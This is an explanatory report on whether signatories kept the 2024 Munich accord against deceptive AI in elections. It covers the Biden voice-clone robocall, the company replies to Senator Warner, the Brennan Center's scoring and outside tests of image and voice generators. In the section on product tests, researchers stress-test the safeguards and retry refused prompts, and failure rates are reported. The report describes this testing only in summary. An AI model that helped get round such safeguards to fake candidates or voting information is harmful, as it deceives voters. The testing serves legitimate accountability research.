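# The 2024 Munich accord on deceptive AI in elections, and whether its signatories kept it

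## What the companies promised, and what would count as breaking it

Twenty technology companies announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, a voluntary pledge, at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Seven more joined later. The pledge is also called the AI Elections Accord or the Munich Tech Accord. The signatories promised to counter convincing AI-made audio, video and images that could deceive voters in that year's elections, in which more than four billion people in over 40 countries could vote.

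### From New Hampshire to Munich

By then, voters had encountered deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered recordings of people saying or doing things they did not. Bond (2024), in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, pointed to an apparently AI-made clip from Slovakia's September 2023 election, in which a leading candidate seemed to claim to be rigging the vote.

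The best-documented case came from New Hampshire. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary, potential voters received an automated call in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them to "save your vote for the November election". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, traced the call to a political consultant, Steve Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script, an acquaintance generated the voice with software from the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls under the phone number of a local Democrat helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. A state jury later acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, and he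 said he would not pay the fine, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025).

ElevenLabs signed the accord less than four weeks after the call. The joint press release (Truepic, 2024) lists the first 20 signatories. Five run social networks: Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn. OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI, Inflection AI, Adobe and ElevenLabs make tools that generate text, images or voices. The others are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, the security firms McAfee and TrendMicro, the chip designer Arm, Truepic and Nota. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, was not among them. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, noted its absence and called X's signing one of the day's biggest surprises, since Elon Musk had sharply cut its content-moderation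 teams.

The final list, in the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, includes seven signatories that joined after the launch: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. Some accounts imply that they signed at the launch. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), for example, says 27 companies signed in Munich in February 2024, but Daum's *LG joins global front countering deepfake content* put the total at 23 when LG joined. The timing matters when comparing companies, because late signatories had less of the year in which to act.

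### The case for acting together

Microsoft reportedly led the effort to form the coalition. In the Munich Security Conference's account of the launch (2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI "didn't create election deception" but that the companies had to ensure it did not "help deception flourish".

Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), a blog post Smith published the same day, explains the reasoning. Fakes had become cheap to make. A Microsoft lab had used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to produce realistic videos of Smith giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, languages he barely speaks. The problem also involved both the companies whose tools can make deepfakes and the companies whose services can spread them. Safeguards on legitimate tools would make abuse harder, but states and other determined actors would build their own tools or strip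 the identifying marks from a file, so companies would have to detect fakes together and share what they found. Smith added that the industry could not protect elections alone, and should not, because no technology executive had been elected to run a country.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the same point to Bond, saying that AI-made content moves quickly between platforms, so each company's defences depend on everyone else's. This is a sound argument for coordination, because a label one company attaches to an image helps voters only if the platform where the image ends up can read the label and chooses to show it.

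### What the accord covers

The accord applies to Deceptive AI Election Content. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines this as convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively fake or alter how candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" look, sound or act. The definition also covers AI-made media that give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

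The accord does not cover text, so it excludes a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date and an AI-written fake news article. It also excludes ordinary editing tricks, or "cheapfakes", although the signatories acknowledged that people can use them for the same purposes as deceptive AI content.

The accord covers large public platforms and open foundational models (general-purpose models that others can build on), but not models or demos meant for research or mainly for business customers. A deepfake app that another firm builds on a model sold mainly to businesses would therefore seem to fall outside the accord. The signatories also promised to act only "in line with their own policies and practices" and only "through 2024", so the commitments expired at the end of that year.

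The accord would have only partly covered the Biden call if it had existed in January. The recording was a convincing fake of a politician's voice, and the FCC found that it came from a tool on a public website, so ElevenLabs would have had commitments to meet as the toolmaker. But no phone company signed the accord, and someone who answers a phone call has no file to check for signs of AI.

### How companies mark and detect AI-made media

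Much of the accord relies on three techniques. One is the provenance signal, which is information attached to a file that shows where the file came from and whether AI made or changed it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and labels built on it are called Content Credentials. A camera or image generator records what made the file and when, then signs that record cryptographically so that software can later detect tampering with it.

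The signature protects the record but gives little assurance that the picture is true. As *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains, C2PA's designers did not build it to determine authenticity, and the standard guarantees detection of changes to only certain parts of the file. The record is also easy to remove. A screenshot is enough, and some social media sites drop the data on upload, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report. A platform policy of treating every file without credentials as suspect would work only if genuine content carried them, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out.

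A watermark is embedded in the content itself, often as an imperceptible pattern in the pixels or sound. Google's SynthID is one example. Watermarks withstand more editing than attached metadata, but a platform needs access to the right detector to read them. Microsoft's report recommends using the two together, so that a surviving watermark can point back to the provenance record if the metadata is lost.

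Classifiers estimate from the content itself whether AI made it, so they don't need a mark. They are weaker at detecting output from other companies' models. In May 2024 OpenAI announced new provenance tools in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). By the company's figures, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says it can detect images made by its own software… mostly*, its image classifier caught 98 percent of pictures from its own DALL-E 3 generator but only 5 to 10 percent of those from other AI models.

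The signatories acknowledged such limits in the accord, writing that no solution or combination of solutions could "fully mitigate" the risks. A deepfake that got through in 2024 is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a broken promise.

### The eight commitments

The accord doesn't define a breach, so readers have to infer what would count as one from the verbs in its commitments. Those commitments apply to a company only where they are relevant to its services. Arm, for example, designs chips and runs no social platform, so a commitment to look for deepfakes on such platforms would not apply to it.

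The first commitment, on technology, has three parts: "supporting the development of" tools such as classifiers, watermarks and signed metadata; "continuing to invest in" provenance; and "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic output from models in scope. Funding C2PA work or adding Content Credentials to an image generator would satisfy it. A generator company would breach it by doing no work on marking during 2024, but not if its images were still unmarked in December and it could point to a project under way. A US senator later used firmer wording in letters to technology companies, asking them to attach credentials to "any media created using your products" (Warner, 2026).

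The second commitment was "assessing models in scope" for the risk of election fakes, with the aim of improving controls. A round of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce such fakes, would be enough to keep it. Releasing a covered model without assessing that risk at all would break it. The companies did not promise to publish the results or to hold back a model that did badly.

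The third promise is "seeking to detect" deceptive content on a company's own platforms. The accord's examples of what this "might include" range from detection software to a form for reports from the public. A platform keeps this promise if it has at least one working method of this kind, however many fakes it misses, and breaks it if it has none.

The fourth commitment is "seeking to appropriately address" the content that a company detects. Labels, added context or a published policy would all count. A company would most clearly break this commitment if it identified a deceptive deepfake of a candidate and did nothing about it, with no claim that it was satire or other legitimate expression. The commitment covers only content that a company detects, so a company that searches less thoroughly has less to address.

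The fifth commitment, on cooperation, was to "sharing best practices and exploring pathways to share" tools and technical signals. A few meetings would satisfy it, even if no company shared a signal, and only a company that stayed away from all such exchange would clearly breach it. The wording is loosest here, although Smith's case for the accord depended on companies passing on what they detected.

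The sixth commitment, "providing transparency to the public", is firmer because it isn't qualified by "seeking" or "exploring". A company could satisfy it by publishing a policy on election deepfakes or an update on provenance research. A company that said nothing publicly about this work throughout 2024 would break it, and an outsider could establish that without access to the company's systems. But the accord sets no minimum amount of detail, so a single short web page might be enough.

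The seventh commitment, "continuing to engage" with civil society groups and academics through "established channels or events", requires little new. A company that already met such groups only had to continue, and would breach the commitment by cutting them off. The eighth is "supporting efforts to foster public awareness". A media-literacy campaign, a grant or an open-source detection tool would satisfy it, and a company that did nothing of this kind all year would breach it.

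None of the eight commitments requires a company to remove a deepfake. The Brennan Center (2024), a US law and policy institute, wrongly described the accord as including a commitment to remove deceptive content when needed. Microsoft separately promised, in Smith's blog post, to "remove and ban" such content from LinkedIn and its gaming network. The accord sets no metrics, audits or penalties, and its only deadline is the end of the year. Its seven goals, listed before the commitments, include "collective efforts to evaluate" how the companies had dealt with deceptive content, but no commitment addresses that goal.

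### First reactions

Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gave the companies some credit but told O'Brien and Swenson that the language was not "quite as strong as one might have expected". Lisa Gilbert of the advocacy group Public Citizen welcomed the pledge in *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*, but called on AI companies to hold back risky technology, especially text-to-video tools, until adequate safeguards existed. OpenAI had unveiled such a tool the day before the accord's launch.

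The media-policy group Free Press doubted the companies because of their record. Its counsel Nora Benavidez said in Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) that voluntary promises "simply aren't good enough" and that automated tools needed human reviewers. The group had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023, including rules on election misinformation. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, a think tank, objected in Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation* (2024) that the accord did not cover text or deal with open or jailbroken models that leave out C2PA data.

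The Brennan Center called the pledges unenforceable and pointed out that companies had no duty to report progress and outsiders had no benchmarks for judging it. It said about half the signatories had made similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, and that nobody could judge those either without reports. It asked for monthly figures on staff and money, the results of risk assessments, and the amount of AI-made content removed.

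Clegg replied to such criticism that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was no attempt to impose "a straitjacket on everybody". That is a fair answer to anyone who wanted one removal rule for 20 very different businesses, but it does not answer the Brennan Center's complaint, since companies with different policies can still publish comparable numbers. The Brussels economic think tank Bruegel offers a better defence in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024). It argues that the criticisms were valid but beside the point, because no government could have put binding rules in place before the year's votes. Even so, Bruegel expected the least prepared signatories to at least be transparent and exchange good practice.

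### Three tests

The accord's text contains little to measure conduct against, so deciding whether a company kept it takes three tests, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

A company passes the action test if it did something of the kind that a commitment names. The test is easy to pass because, as Bond observed at the launch, the accord largely described work already under way. Meta, TikTok and Google, for instance, already required users to disclose realistic AI-made content. A company could therefore pass by carrying on as before, so passing does not show that the accord changed anything.

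The disclosure test is whether the company told the public what it did. This test follows directly from the sixth commitment, and public documents can settle it. A company can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. It may have worked hard but published nothing, which broke the transparency commitment and left outsiders unable to credit the rest of its work. Another company may have done little but published a long self-report, meaning its own account that nobody outside has checked.

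The effect test is whether voters encountered less deceptive AI content than they would have without the accord. The signatories never promised that result, so failing this test is not a breach, but the result was their stated purpose. This test is the hardest of the three to apply because the accord included no baseline count of deepfakes against which to measure a decline.

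## What the companies reported doing

The first evidence on whether the signatories kept the accord comes from the companies' own reports, which they made in two main rounds in 2024. They replied to a US senator in the spring and summer, and posted updates on the accord's website in September.

### Warner's letters

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, backed the accord at its launch. Three months later he told reporters it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). On 14 May he wrote to 26 signatories and gave them ten days to answer. His office's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024) lists every signatory except Zefr as a recipient.

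Warner told the companies that the accord's impact would be measured by the "efficacy – and durability" of what they did. His nine questions covered provenance signals, public education, help for journalists and civil society groups, work with candidates and election officials, and detection tools. He also asked how victims of impersonation could report it, and whether platforms would join a common database of content that broke their rules. The only figure he requested was the engagement rate of the education campaigns. He did not ask how many election deepfakes a company had found.

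TikTok replied by the deadline, OpenAI five days late and X two weeks late. Senator Warner published the replies on 7 August. MeriTalk (2024), a news site covering government technology, counted 19 replies. Warner's office now lists 20, including one from ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden call. Its letter is dated 8 August, eleven weeks after the deadline. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not reply, and Microsoft answered for its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub.

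In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), published by his office, Senator Mark Warner credited many of the companies with having clear policies against misuse and testing models before release. But he saw a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced those policies. He said few of them gave users clear ways to report impersonation and have it corrected. With the election less than 100 days away, he was also "deeply concerned" that the industry had no robust, standard way to share information about harmful AI-made content.

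The platforms' replies support that last criticism. Asked about a common database, TikTok (2024) said it "welcomes the opportunity to join additional initiatives", but did not commit to joining one. Fernández (2024), writing as X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada, said X would "continue to explore ways to collaborate" with other signatories. Neither answer breaks the accord, because the companies had promised only to explore ways of sharing. TikTok did better on reporting channels than Warner's general verdict suggests. It described an in-app menu that let any user report a video as a deepfake.

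### The September updates

The second round, the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), covers February to September. It has 14 entries, from Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, GitHub, Google, LG, LinkedIn, McAfee, Meta, Microsoft, Nota, OpenAI, TikTok and Truepic. The Brennan Center says that fewer than half of the 27 signatories reported, although 14 is slightly more than half. Ownership probably explains the difference. If GitHub and LinkedIn count as part of Microsoft, 12 of 25 companies reported, which is just under half.

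Amazon, Arm, IBM, Intuit, Snap, Stability AI, TrendMicro, TrueMedia and X had answered Warner but posted no update. Nota posted an update but had not answered Warner. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Zefr did neither, although Zefr had received no letter. That does not prove a breach, because a company could have met the transparency commitment on its own website, but these four are the first companies to check.

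The updates followed no common format. Google sorted its measures by the accord's numbered commitments, while Nota wrote three sentences, only one of which described an action it had taken.

LG reported at length, but its main example does not show that it kept the accord's first commitment, to develop technology against Deceptive AI Election Content. The example was ChatEXAONE, an "Enterprise AI Agent" that LG AI Research launched in August 2024 to make LG Group employees more productive. LG argued that the product served this commitment because it cites sources for its answers, and deception thrives where people cannot check sources. But the accord excludes models meant mainly for business use, and citations in a workplace assistant do not mark or detect a faked recording of a candidate. LG also cited an AI ethics curriculum, developed with UNESCO, that was due by 2026, well after the commitments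 expired. Its existing AI classes for young people are more relevant, and may have met the eighth commitment, which was to support public awareness.

### Companies that make AI tools

OpenAI's main measure was attaching provenance data in the C2PA format to images from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time. By September it did this for every image created or edited with the model, both in ChatGPT and through the API. It had also added an inaudible watermark to the output of Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, and planned to add C2PA data to the output of Sora, its video model. Neither Voice Engine nor Sora was generally available, and withholding them probably limited election fakes more directly than marking their output would have.

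In her reply to Warner, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs acknowledged that the company's image classifier was weak on pictures from other AI models (Makanju, 2024). OpenAI was offering research laboratories and journalism nonprofits access to the classifier so they could test it.

ElevenLabs let anyone upload a recording to its AI Speech Classifier, which estimates whether the audio came from an ElevenLabs tool. Its letter to Warner, as the Brennan Center (2025) summarised it, also described "no go" voices, a safeguard that blocks the cloning of people such as active political candidates. Only users who had verified their contact and billing details could clone a voice, and ElevenLabs said it could trace a recording back to the account that made it. In July it gave Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, access to its data and models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Tied to Fake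 Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* (2024) linked that deal to the concerns that followed the Biden call. These measures address what went wrong in New Hampshire more directly than anything else in the two rounds. ElevenLabs did not say in its update how many cloning attempts it had blocked or accounts it had banned.

Anthropic reported running what it calls Policy Vulnerability Testing before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In June it published its method and a set of quantitative evaluations. It said the results had led to better safety systems. In May it also tightened its rules against using its products to interfere with elections. For US users it was building a system to spot election questions and redirect people to reliable information, according to Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor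 AI-based content* (2024). OpenAI sent ChatGPT users who asked where to vote to CanIVote.org, a site with official voting information. Both redirects may have helped voters, but they deal with written answers, which the accord does not cover. Much of Anthropic's testing also falls outside the accord, because its model, Claude, mainly produces text.

Other toolmakers relied on marking AI-generated content. Adobe attached Content Credentials to images from its Firefly models, and Google extended its SynthID watermark to text, audio, images and video. Amazon put invisible watermarks in pictures from its Titan image generator, but its checking tool recognised only Titan's output. Adobe told Warner that it did not yet consider detection tools accurate enough and was concentrating on provenance instead.

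### Platforms

The platforms' most important new step was to start reading marks that other companies had attached to files. In May TikTok became the first video-sharing platform to read Content Credentials. This let it automatically label AI-made images and videos, including any that OpenAI had marked, as long as the marks survived. Meta began labelling pictures from other companies' image generators the same month, using signals agreed across the industry. LinkedIn added a small "Cr" icon that users could click to see a file's history. Brad Smith had argued for this kind of coordination in February.

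TikTok warned Warner that the number of automatic labels might grow only gradually until more companies adopted the standard. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in September, Meta's Nick Clegg conceded that hostile actors such as Russian networks would not add the marks (*Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024*, 2025). He therefore put more weight on finding and removing the networks of fake accounts behind their material.

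For unmarked files, the platforms relied heavily on users' honesty. YouTube required creators to disclose realistic content they had meaningfully altered or generated with AI. It put a label in the video's description, and a more prominent one on the player for election content. Meta had a similar rule for realistic video and audio, and since January, before the accord, it had required political advertisers to disclose AI-made or digitally altered material. In September, Meta made its "AI info" label less visible by moving it into the post's menu where it detected that AI had only edited the content.

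TikTok reported that more than 37 million creators had used its tool for labelling their own AI-made content. This is weak evidence of whether TikTok kept the accord, because the figure covers AI content of every kind and the count began in the autumn of 2023, before the companies signed. TikTok gave the same figure in its letter of 24 May and its September update, so the update adds no information about the months between.

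In a June letter, Fernández told Warner that X was still working on a way for users to label AI-made content and was "exploring" methods of detecting it. X had rules against deceptive synthetic media. The longest part of the letter concerned Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections that appear under posts. A note becomes visible only if contributors who have disagreed in the past rate it as helpful. Some contributors can attach a note to an image or video, and X then shows it on every post with matching media. By X's count, about 3,500 such notes appeared on more than 331,000 posts.

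X's Community Notes add context to posts, and the accord's wording is loose enough to allow them. But volunteers do most of the work, and X said notes took a median of five hours to appear in the first days of the Israel–Hamas war, although a note on an image or video appears immediately on later copies.

### Microsoft's account to the Senate

Microsoft gave the fullest public account of its work. On 18 September, 48 days before the US election, Smith testified to Warner's committee alongside Clegg and Google's Kent Walker. X declined to send anyone. Warner again asked "where is the beef?" and complained that progress since Munich had been uneven.

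In his written testimony, *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries*, Smith (2024) reported that Russia, Iran and China were all running operations aimed at the election, but that AI had so far been "less impactful than many had feared". Several of his examples had little to do with AI. A Russian group had staged a video of supposed supporters of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, attacking a supporter of Donald Trump, which received at least five million impressions. The senators spent much of the hearing on Russian copies of the Fox News and Washington Post websites. The accord covers neither staged video nor fake news pages, so the signatories could have kept every commitment without acting on either.

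Smith still expected deepfakes to matter, above all in the last 48 hours before the vote. He based this on Slovakia, where he said a Russian group had released the fake recording two days before polling day. He said the group spread it on Telegram through the private account of an official's spouse, and that a senior Russian official backed up the story the same day. Smith also told the senators that Microsoft had seen a Russian group post an AI-enhanced video that morning of Harris saying things she had never said.

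Senator Jon Ossoff asked what each company would do if a proven deepfake of a candidate appeared just before the election and nobody could trace it to a foreign actor. Clegg said Meta would label it and could also reduce its circulation. Smith agreed that labelling and alerting the public were essential, and Walker added that Google would notify the government's foreign influence task force. None of them said in reply that his company would remove it, which is consistent with the accord, since it did not require removal.

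Smith reported progress on the accord's main aims. Microsoft had marked AI output by adding Content Credentials to all images from its most popular consumer image tools, including Bing Image Creator and Copilot. It had also begun helping campaigns and newsrooms sign their genuine material through an app built with Truepic. The Republican National Convention had used credentials on more than 4,000 images. Microsoft had trained a detection model on about 200,000 examples of real and AI-made content. In February, it had opened a portal where candidates could report deceptive AI content on its consumer services at any hour. Smith did not say how many reports Microsoft had received or what it had done about them.

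He gave more figures for education, saying that Microsoft had held more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries for over 4,700 people involved in politics. Microsoft and OpenAI had also set up a $2 million fund for AI education. The recipients included a programme for older Americans, the election-support body International IDEA, the Partnership on AI and C2PA. Microsoft had helped found C2PA, and OpenAI sat on its steering committee.

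### Activity and effect

CyberScoop quoted Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, asking of the companies, "what exactly are they doing and to what extent is it effective?" The companies' self-reports describe a fair amount of what they did, but almost all the numbers in them count activity, such as sessions held, creators using a label or dollars granted, rather than its effects.

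Microsoft's awareness campaigns outside the United States reached more than 350 million people but produced fewer than three million engagements, or less than one for every hundred people reached. Neither figure measures whether people became harder to fool. Spending figures don't measure effectiveness either. When Senator Michael Bennet asked how much the companies were investing to protect elections, Clegg first answered that Meta had around 40,000 people working on safety and security. Bennet said he was "deeply skeptical" of such numbers because they did not show the investment, and asked about capital expenditure instead. Clegg then gave a figure of about $5 billion over the past year, which covers far more than elections.

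To show whether its measures worked, a platform could report how many people saw a deceptive deepfake before the platform acted, or what share of known fakes it caught. A voice-cloning company could report how often its blocks stopped someone from imitating a candidate, and how often testers got past them. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, looked for figures on the measures' impact and found none.

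X came closest to reporting the effect of its work. Fernández cited outside research in which users reposted a post 61 percent less often after it received a Community Note, and another study that found a drop of about half. Unlike the training and labelling totals, those figures describe a change in what people did. But they cover misleading posts in general, with no separate result for AI-made media or elections, and they measure a post's spread only after a note appears.

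## How outsiders checked the reports and the products

The accord gave outsiders no right to inspect a signatory's work, so they could only score what the companies had written or test their products. The Brennan Center's review of all 27 signatories, published on 13 February 2025, was the fullest attempt at scoring.

### How the Brennan Center scored the companies

The Brennan Center used three sets of company reports: the replies to Senator Warner, the September updates, and responses it gathered in December 2024 by asking all signatories what they had done on each commitment. Twelve companies answered the December request.

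The reviewers rated each company on each commitment, separately for each set of reports. The Brennan Center's method appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), defines the three possible ratings. A company earned "commitment met per self-report" if it described specific actions that covered most of the accord's examples. It earned a partial rating if its evidence was thin or covered only some of them. Companies that filed no report, or whose report skipped the commitment, were rated "commitment not met or no information provided". A company's final rating on each commitment was the best it received across the three sets of reports.

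The reviewers marked a commitment "not applicable" if a company said the commitment did not apply to it, or if the company could not reasonably comply given its products. Arm, for instance, did not have to show a policy on deepfakes. The reviewers also excused Arm, Gen, McAfee and TrendMicro from the transparency commitment. This exemption is harder to justify, because any company can tell the public what it is doing.

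They accepted every claim as true without checking it against outside information. A "met" rating therefore means a company described enough activity, whether or not it happened as described.

### What the scores show

About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, which matches 22 of the 26 he wrote to if GitHub and LinkedIn count as having answered through Microsoft. The Brennan Center counted responses from fewer than half of the companies on each of the other two occasions. Across all three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments.

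Six companies responded every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Google and OpenAI earned "met" on all eight commitments, but LG finished with no "met" ratings. The final ratings in the Brennan Center's company-by-company file add up to 75 "met", 59 partial, 62 "not met" and 20 "not applicable".

A "not met" rating means that a company reported nothing about a commitment, which does not prove that it did nothing to keep it. Across the three sets of reports, 65.5 percent of these ratings went to companies that had filed no report. The rest went to companies that reported but left a commitment out, as Anthropic did with public education in its letter to Warner.

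Failing to report is most relevant to the transparency commitment. Four companies had reported nothing by September 2024. Gen and Inflection then answered the December request, but NetApp and Zefr did not, although Zefr had had one fewer chance to report. Unless they published something elsewhere, NetApp and Zefr are the signatories most likely to have broken this commitment.

Google's ratings on public education show how much depended on what a company chose to report. In its letter to Warner, Google listed election information panels, €25 million for media literacy programmes and support for a global fact-checking fund, and the reviewers rated this "met". In its later update, in September, it said only that it supported media literacy efforts, which they rated "partial". In January 2025 Google answered the Brennan Center's request on this point by referring back to the September update,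 and the reviewers rated that answer "met". The inconsistency did not change Google's final rating, but it suggests that small differences between companies' scores mean little.

The scoring was also stricter than the accord on transparency. ElevenLabs received only a partial rating because it had not published figures on removed content or updates on provenance research. The accord lists both as examples of what a company might do, and ElevenLabs had published its rules on election content, so a company could keep its promise and still get a partial rating.

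### The replies to the December request

The Brennan Center used the same email to ask several companies about the accord and about the AI safety commitments that some of them had made to the White House in July 2023, which made the answers harder to interpret. Inflection organised its reply around the White House commitments. Google addressed the accord mainly by linking to the September update, then discussed the White House commitments at length, including its work on protein structures and weather forecasting.

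Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described general safety testing of the company's new models, including for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but did not mention elections. Based on this reply, the reviewers raised Amazon's rating from partial to "met" on the commitment to assess models for the risk of election fakes. That rating is too generous, because a company can test a model for weapons risks without testing whether it will produce fakes of candidates.

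Microsoft stayed closer to the subject. It reported that its US awareness campaign had delivered more than 30 million impressions and sent more than 20,000 visits to official election websites. That is about one visit for every 1,500 impressions, but the visits are at least something voters did. Microsoft also said it had trained over 3,000 people in hundreds of sessions on deepfakes, although in September it had reported over 4,700 people in about 150 sessions. The two counts may cover different events, but reviewers who took company figures as given could not tell.

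TikTok said that, of the videos it removed in the third quarter of 2024 for breaking its integrity and authenticity rules, it had found more than 97 percent before anyone reported them. Those rules cover much more than AI fakes of candidates, and the figure leaves out every video that TikTok missed.

### Tests of image generators

Product tests avoid the main weakness of the Brennan Center's review because testers do not have to rely on what companies say. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a non-profit that campaigns for regulation of technology companies, tested four image generators in February 2024, the month the companies signed the accord. Three belonged to signatories: OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The fourth was Midjourney.

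Researchers wrote 40 prompts about the US election and tried each on all four tools, making 160 test runs. Half the prompts asked for pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, and the rest asked for scenes suggesting fraud or intimidation at the polls. If a tool refused or produced a poor image, the researchers tried to get round its safeguards. They recorded a failure when at least two of three assessors found an image realistic and potentially misleading.

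The tools failed in 41 percent of runs overall. ChatGPT Plus failed in 28 percent, DreamStudio in 35 percent, Image Creator in 38 percent and Midjourney in 65 percent. The split between the two kinds of prompt matters more for judging the accord than these totals do. ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every image of a candidate, so all their failures came from the voting prompts, on which ChatGPT Plus failed in 55 percent of runs and Image Creator in 75 percent.

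The accord covers only some of those voting images. A picture of a polling place with a "closed" sign falls within the definition because it could mislead people about where to vote. A picture of ballots in a dumpster probably falls outside, even though someone alleging fraud could use it, because it impersonates nobody and gives no false voting instructions. OpenAI and Microsoft did well on fake pictures of the two candidates, the accord's central concern. DreamStudio's score makes it look better than it was. The tool rarely refused a request and often passed only because its pictures contained obvious errors.

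These results are best read as a baseline, because the companies had had almost no time to act on their promises. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later said it produced the images after the accord's launch, but its report dates the test only to February. Microsoft did not later report any assessment of its models for election risks to Warner, on the accord's website or to the Brennan Center, which rated it "not met" on that commitment. Image Creator's results on voting scenes make that omission more serious.

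In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, a Princeton team (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) tested image generators from two signatories, OpenAI and Stability AI, and from StarryAI, which had not signed the accord. They turned 200 headlines about eight politicians into 400 prompts and sent all 400 to each company every week from early August to the end of November, a total of 7,200 requests per company. The headlines came from both reliable and unreliable news sites, so the prompts resembled real political discussion more closely than a list written to provoke failures would.

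The two signatories, OpenAI and Stability AI, blocked 17 and 15 percent of the requests respectively, and StarryAI blocked none. Despite the similar totals, the signatories' systems behaved very differently. OpenAI's also rewrote the prompts it accepted, replacing politicians' names with general descriptions. Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1 percent did after rewriting. A user who asked for Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, would get an unnamed male politician. Greene and colleagues concluded that this made the tool much less useful for political deepfakes. They also cited OpenAI's statement that it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the election.

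Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October. Two weeks before the vote, its blocking rate jumped to about 64 percent of all prompts, and to 96 percent for prompts about people on the two presidential tickets. The rate fell back two weeks after the election. The researchers found no clear change in the company's policy to explain the jump.

The Brennan Center gave Stability AI six partial ratings, one "not met" and one "met", which was for detection. The company earned the "met" by telling the reviewers in January 2025 that it screened prompts sent through its API, the channel through which other software uses its models, and that moderators looked for election misinformation. That may well be true of the period after late October, but for most of the autumn the company's filters let through nearly everything in the test by Greene and colleagues, which used the same API.

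Many of the test's prompts described ordinary events such as speeches and rallies, so allowing them did not necessarily break Stability AI's rules or the accord. The researchers counted blocked and rewritten prompts but did not rate how convincing the pictures were.

### The test of voice-cloning tools

Voice cloning mattered more to the accord's origins because of the fake Biden call. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six popular voice-cloning tools for its report *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). Researchers tried to make each tool produce five false statements, including a warning not to vote and a confession of election fraud, in the voices of eight politicians from the United States, Britain and the European Union. A tool failed one of its 40 tests if the result was convincing and recognisably the politician.

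The tools failed 193 of the 240 tests, or 80 percent. ElevenLabs, the only signatory among the six, failed 14 of its 40. The other five failed 179 of 200, or about 90 percent. ElevenLabs blocked all 25 attempts to use the voices of the five American and British politicians, but none of the 15 involving Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton. One of those 15 recordings was unconvincing and did not count as a failure.

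ElevenLabs told NPR that it blocked the voices of "public figures at high risk of misuse" and recognised "that there is further work to be done", according to OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024). The test supports both statements, since the company's block list worked but left out leading European politicians shortly before the European Parliament elections in June. This is good evidence that ElevenLabs had acted on election fakes, but weaker evidence that it did so because of the accord, as the Biden call had already given it a strong motive.

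### X and the Harris voice video

X did worst among the large platforms in the Brennan Center's review. Its only report was its letter to Warner. X received three "not met" ratings, on technology, model assessment and cooperation, and four partial ones. On detection, it wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no method of finding AI fakes. Its only "met" rating was for addressing deceptive content, based on its written policies.

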